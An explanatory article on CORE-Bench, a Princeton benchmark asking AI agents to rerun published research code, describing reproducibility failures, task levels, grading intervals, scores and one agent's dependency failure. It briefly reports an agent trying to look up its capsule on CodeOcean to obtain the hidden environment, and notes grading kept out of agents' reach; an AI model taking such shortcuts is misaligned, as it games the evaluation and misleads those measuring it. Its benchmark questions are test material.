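# CORE-Bench: Can AI Agents Rerun Published Research Code, and Why Does Environment Setup Stop Them?

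## What is computational reproducibility, and why does published code stop working?

Computational reproducibility is the ability to get a study's results again by running its authors' code on their data. Much of modern research depends on such code, from regressions in political science articles to machine learning experiments, and some journals now require authors to publish it. But published code often fails to run. CORE-Bench, a benchmark that researchers at Princeton University released in September 2024, tests whether AI agents can get it running. Many of the obstacles the agents face had stopped human researchers for years.

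Suppose a researcher downloads the data behind a 2016 article and a few scripts written in R, a programming language for statistics. The first script fails immediately because its opening line points to a folder that exists only on the author's laptop. She corrects the line, but the script also needs an add-on that she doesn't have. The installer gives her this year's version, in which a function the script uses has been renamed. She finds the 2016 version, but it requires an older version of R. By evening, she still hasn't produced any results to compare with the paper's.

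In *Improving computational reproducibility in the social sciences*, Reiss, Adler and colleagues (2026) attribute many such failures to routine omissions that authors do not recognise as a problem. They distinguish a computational reproduction, which runs the original code on the original data, from a replication, which tests the finding on new data. A successful reproduction therefore shows that the reported numbers came from the reported analysis, but not that the analysis was correct. If a script drops half the sample by mistake, a faithful rerun will repeat the mistake.

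*Exploratory Insights into Barriers and Open Practices for Computational Reproducibility* notes that fields define reproducibility and related terms differently. In *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg and Proebsting (2016) call rerunning published code "repeatability" and reserve "reproducibility" for independent confirmation of a hypothesis. The work on CORE-Bench uses "reproducibility" to mean rerunning the code.

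### What a program needs before it will run

Research scripts are short because they use packages for most of what they do. A package (or library) is a bundle of code that someone else wrote, and a package that a program needs in order to run is called a dependency. Packages have dependencies of their own, which is how version conflicts arise. For example, if a plotting package works only with version 1 of a numerical package and a statistics package works only with version 2, the two can't work together in an ordinary installation, which holds only one version of each package.

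R and Python packages can also depend on system libraries, shared code that belongs to the operating system and that the R or Python installer may not supply. For example, Matplotlib, a Python package for drawing graphs, can fail to install on a machine that lacks FreeType, a font-rendering library that even an experienced Python user may never have heard of.

*Addressing Research Software Sustainability via Institutes* (2021) describes a stack with the project's own scripts at the top, followed by the field's tools, mathematical libraries, compilers and standard libraries, and finally the operating system and hardware. The researcher controls only the scripts, while other people keep changing the layers below. Any of those changes can break a script that nobody has edited.

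The usual way to keep published code working is to put it in a container. A container bundles the operating system's files, system libraries, programming language and packages, so that another machine can run the program in the same software environment its author used. Docker is a widely used tool for this, and it builds the container automatically from instructions in a file called a Dockerfile.

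### How the code breaks

Researchers seldom record which software versions they used. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, examined about 2,100 sets of replication files containing R code, deposited in the Harvard Dataverse repository between 2010 and 2020. Nine sets had a DESCRIPTION file, one standard place for listing dependencies, and four had a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package. Without such a record, R installs the newest version of each package the script names, so the same script can run with different package versions depending on when someone installs them.

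Newer versions of a package break old code when maintainers change its interface, meaning the names of its functions and the inputs they accept. A script that calls a function by its old name crashes, so the reader at least knows that something is wrong. It is worse when a function keeps its name but computes something slightly different, because the script then produces a wrong number without an error. In its discussion of "code rot", *An introduction to Docker for reproducible research* (2014) argues that when an update fixes a bug, reproducing the published result with the original versions is not enough, because researchers will also want to know whether the result holds with the corrected ones.

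Sometimes the old version is no longer available to install. *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024) measured this for Guix, a system for installing software, by trying to re-download the source code of every package in its releases since May 2019. After one year, 96.4% of the sources were still unaltered at their original address, and after five years, 91.5% were. A program needs all its dependencies at once, so if losses were random, a program with ten dependencies would still have all ten available after five years only about 41% of the time. The real odds should be better, since popular packages have more people looking after them and archives hold copies of much that has vanished. Research code also runs into missing packages. When Trisovic and colleagues compared one rerun with its author's original log, some decimals differed, and R had warned that a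 package called SDMTools was not available for the version in use. They thought this might explain the difference.

Code can also stop working because machines differ. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) list differences in operating system (Linux, Windows, macOS) and processor design (the ARM chips in many newer laptops or the older x86 family), as well as old libraries that new hardware cannot run. File paths cause errors too, since a path that starts from the author's home folder is wrong on every other computer. These errors are easy to fix. A simple automatic clean-up by Trisovic and colleagues removed every error that came from R's command for setting the working folder. Other problems are much harder to fix. One researcher told Collberg and Proebsting that the operating system his software ran on no longer existed, and that few people would get the code to work on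 new hardware.

Even when the code runs, random variation can make its results differ from the published ones. Simulations, resampling methods and neural network training all use random numbers, which a computer generates by formula from a starting value called the seed. Unless the seed is fixed so that the same numbers are drawn each time, every run gives a slightly different answer, and the person reproducing the work has to decide how much difference to accept. Fixing the seed does not always help. Reiss and colleagues point out that commercial language models can vary from run to run even at their most deterministic setting.

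Some published code never worked on any machine but its author's, so it is misleading to call its failure decay. *The state of play of reproducibility in Statistics* (2022) examined 93 papers on brain-imaging data in statistics journals. Of the 47 that came with code, 26 had code that ran smoothly, 5 had code that failed, and 16 had code that was not executable, for instance because key files were missing, which a container can't fix if the author never uploaded them.

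The evidence that older code fails more often is also limited. Trisovic and colleagues ran each script under three versions of R and saw some signs of ageing, since R 3.2, from 2015, did best on files deposited in 2016 and 2017. But they found no significant correlation between R version and year of deposit, possibly because every run used the latest packages regardless of R version. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, also found no significant association between a paper's year and its reproducibility among the papers they could test, though they had few papers for any one year.

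### How often people fail

Siegel and colleagues gathered 19 earlier studies into a table to show how widespread the problem is. For each study, the table gives a total and the number of failures, which a reader might mistake for the number of successes. For example, the row for Naudet and colleagues' study of clinical trials lists 17 and 3, and *The academic impact of Open Science*, a literature review, reports that 14 of those 17 trials could be reproduced.

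Two of the larger rows do not match their originals. For Trisovic and colleagues, the table lists 1,480 failures out of 2,000, which applies their 74% failure rate for individual R files to a round number of datasets. An appendix does say that the study counted results rather than papers. In the study itself, 952 files ran to the end on the first attempt and 2,878 stopped with an error. The team left out another 3,829 that exceeded the time limit because they might have finished with more time. After the automatic clean-up, 40% of the files with a clear outcome succeeded. The study's abstract says that 56% failed after cleaning, but in its results 56% is the success rate when the better of the two runs is counted for each file.

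A patient person would have done better than these figures, because nobody was there to read error messages or work out which script to run first. But a file that finishes running has not necessarily produced the published numbers, and the team checked this for only three datasets.

The row for Collberg and Proebsting lists 311 failures among 601 papers, but *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg, Proebsting and Warren, 2015) kept only the 402 papers whose results rested on code. Research assistants could obtain the code and build it (turn the source into a working program) within 30 minutes for 32.3% of the 402, and for 48.3% when given more time. The 311 appears to come from applying the remaining 51.7% failure rate to all 601 papers. That rate also counts papers whose code the team never obtained, so it doesn't fit well in a table about studies with code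 and data available. The team tested only whether the code would build and did not compare results. *Examining “Reproducibility in Computer Science”*, a public re-examination of the work from Brown University, reports that reviewers found 34 systems listed as failing to build did build, so the outcome evidently depends on who attempts it.

Siegel and colleagues did their own count for machine learning, using the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which independent researchers try to reproduce papers from leading venues. They found 28 reports on papers with both code and data available. In 18, the main claims held up completely. The other 10 papers were reproduced only in part, and in 6 cases the participants could not fully reproduce the paper even after talking to the original authors. Raff's 2019 study of 255 machine learning papers, also in the table, is better left aside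 because it appears to concern rewriting the methods from the papers, and the table's 82 failures do not match the 63.5% success rate that *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* gives for it.

More recent results from the social sciences are more encouraging, at least where authors share their files. Miske and colleagues sampled 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. Where both code and data were available, analysts ran the code, adapting it if necessary, and precisely reproduced 75.0% of the papers. The share rises to 88.1% when it includes approximate matches, with effects off by up to 15% and p-values by up to .05. (These percentages are out of 83.2 papers. The total is fractional because claims are counted as shares of a paper, so each claim in a four-claim paper counts as a quarter.) *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and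 political science research* (2026) similarly found that more than 85% of claims reproduced across 110 articles from leading journals that require sharing.

The 25% for unattended R scripts and the 88% for social science papers come from different samples and standards, so the whole difference can't be attributed to human skill. Miske and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison within one sample. For 62.6% of the papers with code and data, the analysts needed to do little beyond executing the code. Another quarter or so, which brings the total to 88.1%, were apparently reproduced only because someone worked on the code first.

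### Why give the job to an agent?

Siegel and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could do that work. A language model on its own only produces text. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and sets its limits. The model writes a command, such as one to install a package. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, including any error messages, and the model then writes the next command. This process, which closely resembles how the researcher with the 2016 article spent her day, repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps or cost.

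One reason to automate reproducibility checks is that they take time and expertise. Siegel and colleagues estimate that testing one paper can take a few hours, and organisers of earlier reproducibility challenges recommended graduate-level expertise in machine learning. AI Snake Oil's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, the post announcing the benchmark, says experts collectively spend "millions of hours every year" on such work, but gives no source for the figure. If an agent could do it, authors could test their files before publication, journals and conferences could check submissions, and researchers could more easily rerun earlier methods to compare with their own.

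The team also chose the task because it is limited in scope. A month before the announcement, the company Sakana AI had presented an "AI Scientist", which it advertised as a system for fully automatic discovery. In the announcement post, the team objected that the system did not check for novelty and that Sakana had not put its papers through human review. Rerunning a study is a far narrower task, and someone who has already run the code successfully knows what the output should be. Siegel and colleagues argued that agents would have to manage this before anyone could trust them with new research, which often requires reproducing older results for comparison. Reiss and colleagues, writing two years later without mentioning the benchmark, see the most promise for coding agents in tasks with clear success criteria, such as finding file paths that will break on another computer or dependencies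 that the author forgot to declare. They add that large-scale systematic evidence is still lacking.

Siegel and colleagues wrote that better scores on their benchmark would "directly translate" into better computational reproducibility in science, but this holds only for papers whose data and code have been shared. Miske and colleagues obtained both for 122 of the 600 papers they examined. For 430 they obtained neither, so an agent would have nothing to run.

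## What does a CORE-Bench task ask an agent to do, and how is it graded?

A CORE-Bench task gives an agent the code and data behind one published paper, along with a few questions about the results. The agent has to get the code running, find the answers in the output and write them to a file called report.json. Siegel and colleagues had already run the code for every paper, so they knew the answers.

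### One task from start to finish

One task comes from a study with figures on homicide rates in Colombia and trust in the police. Its code and data are on CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code in packages called capsules. Each capsule contains scripts, data and a description of the software environment needed to run the scripts.

The task has two questions. The first asks which of two samples, Colombia as a whole or the region of Antioquia, had the lower homicide rate in 2000. The second asks for the p-value (a measure of statistical significance) in the plot "Heard of Meetings", part of a figure on trust in the police. The agent's report.json must pair each question with an answer.

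At the hardest level, the agent starts with the scripts, the data and a README, a text file that explains how to use the code. It reads these to work out which packages the scripts need, installs them and runs the analysis. Running only part of the code can change the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of the benchmark, points out that this study's script sets its random seed at the beginning, so an agent that reruns only the calculation behind the second question will draw different random samples each time.

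A successful run leaves 34 files in the results folder, 21 of them figures. The agent then has to work out which figures the questions refer to and read the answers off them.

Siegel and colleagues printed the log of one attempt at the easiest level, where the agent gets this folder ready-made and doesn't have to run anything. They used CORE-Agent, which they had built for the benchmark, with the language model GPT-4o. The agent picked Figures 2 and 3 and sent them to a vision model (one that can read images). The first attempt failed because the files were PDFs, so the agent converted them to PNG images and tried again. The vision model then returned Colombia as the country with the lower homicide rate.

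The p-value was in Figure A17, which the agent never opened. The vision model processed Figure 3 instead, and its output suggested that the p-value was above 0.05. The agent wrote "Colombia" and "> 0.05" in report.json. One wrong answer is enough to fail a task, so the agent failed because of the p-value, whether or not "Colombia" was right.

### How the team chose the papers

The team wanted tasks that would be hard for agents to solve but easy for researchers to create. With ordinary papers, they would have had to get each paper's code working before writing questions about it. CodeOcean had already done most of this work. Its capsules include a Dockerfile for the software environment and a run file that starts the analysis. The team could rerun a study on CodeOcean's website, note the results and then hide the Dockerfile and run file from the agent.

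They downloaded the details of all 5,090 capsules on CodeOcean and filtered them using ten criteria:

| Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|
| The capsule belongs to a publicly accessible research paper. | The benchmark is about published research. |
| The paper is from computer science, medicine or social science. | This allows comparisons between fields. |
| The code is in Python or R. | This allows comparisons between languages. |
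| The capsule has a README. | Most papers' code has one, according to the team, so the task is more realistic. |
| The code runs in under 45 minutes on CodeOcean's hardware. | The team had limited time and hardware. |
| A relatively simple command runs the code. | The prompt can then explain in English how to run it when the agent has no run file. |
| The output labels its results with figure, table or file names. | The team doesn't have to write questions about disorganised output. |
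| The results vary little from run to run. | A person can verify them. |
| The capsule is smaller than 10 GB. | The team had limited resources. |
| The code also gives its results when the team runs it locally. | This confirms that the capsule is reproducible. |

Filtering by field and language alone leaves 1,657 capsules, with 1,259 in computer science, 270 in social science and 128 in medicine. The 90 papers in the final benchmark are split much more evenly, with 37 from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. The team wanted similar numbers from each field but ran short of suitable capsules in the two smaller ones. As a result, almost one in five medical capsules were included, compared with about one in 34 computer science capsules.

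Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that not all papers meet these criteria, which limits what we can infer from a high score about ordinary research code. They accepted this so that tasks would be clear and high scores attainable. They compare their approach to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that people had confirmed were solvable.

The team then divided the papers into a training set and a test set of 45 each. The training set is for developing agents. For example, the team used agents' mistakes on it to write hints for CORE-Agent. They reported their main results on the test set, which has 18 papers from computer science, 14 from social science and 13 from medicine. Nadgir and colleagues count 22 of these papers in Python and 23 in R.

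Anyone can download the test questions as an encrypted file and open it with the password in the benchmark's public code repository. The encryption is presumably meant to keep the answers out of the text that companies collect to train language models.

Each paper becomes three tasks, one at each difficulty level, for a total of 270. The three tasks share the same questions, so the benchmark has only 181 distinct questions.

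### What the questions ask for

The team wrote the questions by picking values from the results folder after a successful run, such as a model's accuracy or an axis label, for the agent to report. Each paper has one to eight questions, and the average is two.

Some answers are in text, such as the messages a program prints while it runs or a table on a web page. One such question is "Report the test accuracy of the neural network after epoch 10", where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Other answers are in figures, as with the question "From Figure 3 panel A, report the label of the green line."

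Some questions give a figure's number, but others give its title or only describe what it measures, so the agent may have to open several files to find the right one. This was the difficulty in the Colombian task, where the question described the figure on trust in the police. CORE-Agent noted in its log that the file names did not make clear what each figure showed.

Siegel and colleagues count 44 papers with only figure questions, 36 with only text questions and 11 with both. Text questions dominate in computer science, where 25 papers have only text questions. In medicine and social science, most papers have only figure questions. This makes comparisons between fields harder to interpret, because an agent that reads figures badly will do worse in medicine than in computer science even if it is equally good at running the code in both.

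These counts add up to 91 papers, one more than the benchmark contains. The project's website, Princeton University's *CORE*, also lists 91 papers and 273 tasks, so the team may have dropped a paper late in the process.

To keep agents from passing by guessing, the team also gave every task at least one question they thought nobody could guess, such as one with an open-ended numerical answer. In the Colombian task, for example, an agent that picked one of the two samples at random would get the first question right half the time, but it would still need the p-value.

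### Easy, Medium and Hard

The three levels differ in how much of the work the team has already done for the agent.

At the Easy level, the agent gets the complete output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it, as CORE-Agent tried to do with the Colombian figures. The agent doesn't need to run the paper's code.

At the Medium level, the agent gets the Dockerfile and instructions for using it, usually a single Docker command that installs the dependencies and runs all the code. The agent has to run the command, wait for it to finish and then find the answers. This level mainly tests whether an agent can use a terminal (a text window for typing commands), according to *CORE-Bench Medium*, a page of Princeton's public comparison of agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL).

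At the Hard level, the agent gets the code, the data and the README, but no Dockerfile or run file. It has to find out which packages the code needs, install versions that work together, and then turn the prompt's description of how to run the code into a command. It can start looking for the answers only after the code has run successfully. Siegel and colleagues consider this the most realistic level because a researcher who downloads somebody else's code usually starts in the same position.

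The questions are the same at every level, so comparing levels helps show where an agent goes wrong. If an agent passes a task at Medium but fails it at Hard, it can evidently find the answers once the code has run, so the trouble is more likely to be in installing the software or working out how to start the code. A single pair of attempts can't prove this, because agents don't always succeed twice at the same task.

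HAL has a separate leaderboard page for each level, titled *CORE-Bench Easy*, *CORE-Bench Medium* and *CORE-Bench Hard*. The project website calls these levels Retrieve, Easy and Hard, so its "Easy" scores correspond to Medium scores elsewhere.

### The machines the agents work on

An agent trying to get old code running will install packages, change settings and edit files. If it did several tasks on one computer, the changes from one task could break the next or make it easier. Siegel and colleagues therefore give every task its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that behaves like a separate physical one. They rent these machines from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

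The software that manages the process (the evaluation harness) runs on a central computer called the manager. For each task, the manager creates a new Linux virtual machine with an 80 GB disk. The machine has a graphics processor if the paper's code needs one, as many neural networks do. The manager copies the capsule and the agent onto the machine and starts the agent. The agent creates a file called task_completed.log when it finishes. When this file appears, the manager downloads the results and deletes the machine. It then grades the answers itself, so the agent can't tamper with the grading.

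The harness also saves time because it can run tasks on hundreds of machines at once. Each task had a two-hour limit, so running 270 tasks one after another could take up to 22.5 days. With the harness, the whole benchmark took a little over two hours.

The virtual machines have internet access because the agent needs it to install packages. But a capsule's page on CodeOcean could reveal the environment that the agent is supposed to rebuild. After one agent tried to look up its capsule there, the team blocked CodeOcean in the version of the harness they released.

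In the original experiments, the team also stopped an agent once its language model fees for a task reached $4. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, includes a version of CORE-Bench that has no cost limit by default but stops the agent after 30 messages. It also runs the Easy level unless the user chooses another. Two CORE-Bench scores for the same model may therefore not be comparable.

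### How grading works

The grading program checks each answer in report.json against the results of the team's own runs. It looks up each answer by its question, so the agent has to copy the question accurately. The original version marked a correct answer wrong if the agent left off the full stop at the end of the question. The Inspect Evals version ignores such punctuation errors. For CORE-Agent, Siegel and colleagues added an automatic check that report.json existed and contained the right questions.

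A task counts as solved only if all its answers are correct, and an agent's accuracy is the share of tasks it solves. On the test set, each of the 45 tasks is worth about 2.2 percentage points.

This rule can make a task much harder than any one of its questions. If an agent has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all the questions right is about 66% (0.9⁴) for a task with four questions. With eight questions, the most that any paper has, the chance falls to 43%.

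In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. An agent that can't install the software will probably get every question wrong, while one that runs the code has a good chance of getting them all right. When mistakes cluster, the agent solves more tasks than the calculation suggests. If failed installations were the only cause of mistakes, an agent that got 90% of the questions right would also solve 90% of the tasks.

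The rule also gives no credit for partial success. An agent that gets the code running but misreads one of four figures scores zero on the task, the same as an agent that fails to install any packages.

### How close a number has to be

Because of random variation, an agent can do everything right and still get a different number than Siegel and colleagues did. To allow for this, they ran each capsule three times by hand. They accept a numerical answer if it falls within a 95% prediction interval, a range calculated from those three runs that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time.

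Nadgir and colleagues print code for this calculation in the instructions for a later experiment with human participants. The interval is:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their results, which measures how far the results spread around their mean. The 1 under the square root is there because a new run will vary around the true average, and the 1/n is there because the team has to estimate that average from n runs.

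The multiplier t accounts for s also being only an estimate. It comes from a standard statistical table and assumes that the results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much the results vary, so t is large, at about 4.30. It would be 2.26 with ten runs and would approach 1.96 as the number of runs grew.

Suppose the three runs of a program that trains a model give accuracies of 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. Their mean is 0.72 and their standard deviation is 0.01. The square root of 1 + 1/3 is about 1.155, so the margin is 4.30 × 0.01 × 1.155, or about 0.05. The grader accepts any answer from about 0.67 to 0.77.

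This margin is quite generous. An agent that reports 0.76 passes, although none of the three runs came out above 0.73. It passes even if that number came from a mistake, such as training the model for too long. If the team had done ten runs with the same standard deviation, the margin would be about 0.024 and the grader would reject 0.76.

The problem gets worse as results vary more, which is a good reason for the criterion that they should vary little. Siegel and colleagues rejected one capsule that printed a "spike probability" of 0.423 on the first run and 0.783 on the second. If a third run had landed halfway between the two, the interval would have run from about −0.29 to 1.50, and any probability from 0 to 1 would have been graded correct.

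When all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero, and so is the margin. If the program prints 0.72 three times, the interval contains only 0.72, and an agent that reports 0.7200001 is marked wrong.

Only 17 of the 181 questions in CORE-Bench have answers that vary between runs. For the other numerical questions, the interval allows no difference, even from rounding, which later led the grader to reject some correct answers.

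### What counts as the right answer

The grader compares the agent's answers with the output of the code, not with the numbers printed in the paper. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.75 but its code gives 0.72 on every run, the correct answer is 0.72. An agent can earn full marks without opening the paper or noticing the difference.

Siegel and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they wanted to measure whether agents could reproduce the results of running the code, not whether the results in the paper were correct. For the same reason, they saw no need to include papers that fail to reproduce. A journal using an agent to check submissions would need it to recognise such papers, but no CORE-Bench task has "these results cannot be reproduced" as its correct answer.

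## How much of the early failure came from environment setup?

In September 2024, the best agent, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o, solved 60% of the test tasks at the Easy level, 58% at Medium and 21% at Hard. The score dropped sharply at Hard, where the agent no longer got a Dockerfile and had to set up the software itself. But it also failed 40% of the tasks at Easy, where it had nothing to install, so setup can't explain all of its failures. The benchmark has since been declared solved on its leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

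Siegel and colleagues tested two agents, each with GPT-4o and with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and much cheaper model. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent that anyone can download, and CORE-Agent is a version of it that the team adapted to the benchmark. The table shows the share of the 45 test tasks that each pairing of agent and model solved.

| Agent | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
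| CORE-Agent | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| CORE-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT | GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| AutoGPT | GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

CORE-Agent's scores are averages over three runs. The team ran AutoGPT only once to save money, so its 6.7% at Hard means it solved three of the 45 tasks. With so few tasks, chance affects the scores a good deal. If an agent solves 10 of 45, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks is about 13% to 36%.

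### Is the best Hard score 19%, 21% or 22%?

AI Snake Oil and Princeton University's project website both give the agent's score as 22%. That figure apparently comes from a single run, in which the agent solved 10 of 45 tasks. The preprint's 21% is the average of three runs, or 29 successes in 135 attempts.

The journal version by Siegel and colleagues, published in January 2025, gives a lower figure of 19%, most likely because the team changed how it graded one task. Its results for *CORE-Bench Easy* and *CORE-Bench Medium* seem to come from the same runs as the preprint's, since the costs of CORE-Agent with GPT-4o match almost exactly, but seven of the eight scores are lower by exactly one task. Subtracting one task from each of the three Hard runs would lower 21.5% to 19.3%.

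The preprint also gives CORE-Agent's Easy score as 60.60% in two places. That must be a slip, because 81 successes in 135 attempts make 60.00% and 82 make 60.74%. None of these corrections changes the pattern across the levels.

### What the gap between levels measures

CORE-Agent with GPT-4o scored about 2 points lower at Medium than at Easy, a difference of one task. AutoGPT with the same model solved one more task at Medium than at Easy. Running code in a ready-made environment was evidently not much of an obstacle for GPT-4o.

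CORE-Agent's score fell another 36 points, or about 16 tasks, between Medium and Hard. It failed 78.5% of the Hard tasks. It had already lost 40 points at Easy and 2 more at Medium, and it lost the remaining 36 only when the Dockerfile and run file were gone. By this count, a little under half of the failures at Hard came from having to rebuild the environment and work out how to start the code.

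The count probably understates how often setup stopped the agent. If the agent can't install a paper's software and would also have misread its figures, it fails that task at all three levels, and the failure is attributed to reading. If setup and reading failures were independent, the agent would have got through setup on about 37% of tasks (21.5% / 57.8%) and been stopped by it on the other 63%.

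The comparison between levels only works well for a model that can reliably follow the Medium instructions. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives a setup success rate of one half, which would implausibly make the weaker model better at installing software. More likely, GPT-4o-mini did badly at Medium for other reasons. It scored 12 points lower on Medium than on Easy, and in one Medium run it tried to install the packages by hand although its instructions were to use Docker.

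Even for GPT-4o, the 36 points measure more than installation. The agent also has to work out the command that starts the code, so it could install every package correctly and still run the wrong script. It also has less money left for reading the results. The average Hard task used $2.96 of the $4 limit, compared with $1.20 at Medium and $0.64 at Easy.

Defects in the tasks may also have widened the gap. Nadgir and colleagues later found errors in 15 of the 45 Hard tasks, and some of those tasks were unsolvable. A wrong answer key would lower the score at every level, but a task that nobody could solve without the Dockerfile would count as a setup failure however good the agent was.

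Medium isn't a perfect baseline either, because a ready-made container still depends on the machine it runs on. In the Inspect Evals version of CORE-Bench, the Docker command can require a graphics processor, in which case it fails on computers without one. This probably had little effect on the 2024 agents, since their machines had a graphics processor where the code needed it.

The team also read through failed runs and found that agents at Hard often hit the cost limit while still sorting out package versions, sometimes after trying to install the same library several times. This supports the view that installation was the main new difficulty at Hard. But the team didn't publish a count of failures by cause, so we can't say how many of the 16 or so lost tasks came from installation and how many from running the wrong command.

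### Reading the results was the other obstacle

At the Easy level, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o answered 88% of the text questions correctly but only 59% of the figure questions. With GPT-4o-mini the difference was larger, 82% compared with 38%.

When a question was about a figure, an agent could pick the wrong image or misread the right one. Agents did well when all the output was in one file, but when a program produced many figures, they often took the answer from the wrong figure, as CORE-Agent did with the Colombian study.

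An agent that gets the code running at Hard still has to do all this. So if CORE-Agent had solved every installation and command problem, we should expect it to have scored about 58% at Hard, the same as at Medium. That is nearly triple its actual score, but it would still have failed about two in five tasks.

### Why Python papers were easier than R papers

Agents did much better on papers with Python code than on papers with R code. The team suggests two reasons, and only the first has to do with setup. R packages can take much longer to install, and many R capsules produce a complete manuscript as a PDF, which the agent has to search for the answer.

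Some of Python's advantage may also come from the questions, because computer science papers are mostly in Python and mostly have text questions. A better test would be to compare Python and R papers with the same kind of question and check whether the gap between the two languages grows from Medium to Hard. If it did, installation would be the likely cause.

### Did more money or more attempts help?

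To test whether agents were failing because they ran out of money during long installations, the team raised the limit on the training set's Hard tasks from $4 to $10 per task. CORE-Agent's accuracy with GPT-4o rose from 26% to 31%, which is about two more tasks out of 45. Its accuracy with GPT-4o-mini didn't change. Agents that were stuck at $4 tended to stay stuck when they could spend more.

GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4o only when the spending limit was below about $2.50 per task. This is presumably because its tokens, the fragments of text that companies charge for, cost less than a twentieth as much, so it could do far more work before the money ran out.

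The team also reports that successful tasks cost $0.54 on average and failed ones $2.59, and concludes that agents succeed quickly or not at all. These averages can't both describe the Hard runs on the test set, where the overall average was $2.96, higher than either. They fit quite well if the team pooled all three difficulty levels, which would give an overall average of about $1.64, close to the actual $1.60. In that case, part of the difference arises because Hard tasks cost more and fail more often. The test with the $10 limit is better evidence that money wasn't the main problem.

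Starting again from scratch helped somewhat more. Over three runs on the Hard test tasks, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o solved 14 of the 45 tasks (31.1%) at least once but only 4 (8.9%) every time. Together with the total of 29 successes, these figures tell us how often it solved each task:

| Successes in three runs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 31 |

Luck played a part in the ten tasks that the agent solved in only one or two of its three runs. But if the agent had been equally likely to solve every task, with a 21.5% chance on each run, it would have solved about 52% of the tasks at least once and only 1% all three times. Its actual successes were concentrated in far fewer tasks, so most of the failures depended on the particular task and not just on luck.

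The agent never solved 31 of the tasks at Hard. In an average run at Easy, where somebody else had already run the code, it failed only 18 tasks, so it could solve at least 13 of those 31 at Easy.

The 31.1% is also more than a user could rely on, because a task counts as solved if any of the three runs got it right. A user without the answer key would have to work out which run was right.

### How AutoGPT became CORE-Agent

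AutoGPT solved 6.7% of the Hard tasks with GPT-4o, and CORE-Agent solved 21.5% with the same model, so the improvement came from the scaffold. According to AI Snake Oil, the scaffold changes took a few person-days. The team had also built an agent for the benchmark from scratch, which took far longer and did worse.

Some improvements went into both agents. The team gave each of them a tool for sending images to a vision model, for example, and shortened long outputs that would otherwise have caused an error. The changes that only CORE-Agent received came from studying AutoGPT's mistakes on the training set:

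| Level | AutoGPT's mistake | Change in CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| All | It left out report.json or copied the questions wrongly. | A program checks the file before the agent finishes. |
| Easy | It took answers from the wrong file without looking at the others. | The prompt tells it to list all the output files and examine the five most relevant ones for each question. |
| Medium | It used environment variables (names that stand for values such as the current folder), which its command tool didn't support. | The prompt tells it to write out full paths. |
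| Hard | It installed packages one at a time, whenever the code failed. | The prompt tells it to work out which packages the code needs and install them before running anything. |

Each level also keeps the hints from the levels below it. The printed prompt contains an instruction to "include" environment variables, followed by an explanation of how to avoid them, so the instruction is presumably missing the word "not".

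The Hard hint replaces trial and error with a plan. AutoGPT would run the script, find that a package was missing, install it and run the script again, often many times. Each installation could also change the version of a package already installed. An agent that reads the README and the code first can see most of what it needs and look for compatible package versions.

Another Hard instruction dealt with a problem in the scaffold itself. AutoGPT's own command for running Python files couldn't use the packages the agent had installed, so an agent could install everything correctly and still get an error about a missing package. CORE-Agent's prompt banned the command and required the agent to run Python through the terminal instead.

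It is hard to tell how much these two instructions helped, because the team added them with all the others. CORE-Agent also gained 24 points at Easy, where there was nothing to install, so better reading and the check on report.json must explain part of the improvement at Hard. But setup seems to have improved too. CORE-Agent's score at Hard was 37% of its score at Medium, compared with 18% for AutoGPT. This evidence is weak because AutoGPT's figure is based on only three solved tasks.

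Planning ahead also doesn't help much when the authors never recorded which software versions they used. An agent could follow the hint perfectly and still install the wrong ones.

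## How do dependency errors, missing files and brittle environments stop an agent?

In a 2024 run, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o installed the wrong version of one package and never recovered. The task, capsule-8807709, came from a study that simulates several things spreading through a network at once, such as a disease and people's awareness of it. Siegel and colleagues printed much of the agent's log, so we can follow the failure almost step by step.

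### A search for one version number

The agent read the README and the main script, epidemic.py, and then tried to install the packages listed in requirements.txt. This was sensible, because Czuba and Bródka (2021) tell users on the code's GitHub page, *Network diffusion examples*, to create a Python 3.7 environment and install the packages from that file. But the folder the agent received didn't contain it. Perhaps the authors left it out of the capsule because CodeOcean supplies the environment anyway.

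Without the list, the agent had to work out the dependencies from the code:

1. It ran epidemic.py. Python stopped because it couldn't find a module called network_diffusion.
2. It searched the web, found the package on PyPI (the public index from which Python's installer, pip, downloads packages) and installed it. It didn't ask for a particular version, so pip chose a recent one, 0.14.4.
3. It ran the script again. Python now found the package but couldn't import something called MultiSpreading from it.
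4. It looked up the version it had installed and searched the package's files for a class called MultiSpreading. There was none.
5. It installed two more packages that had nothing to do with the error, ran the script a third time and got the same message.

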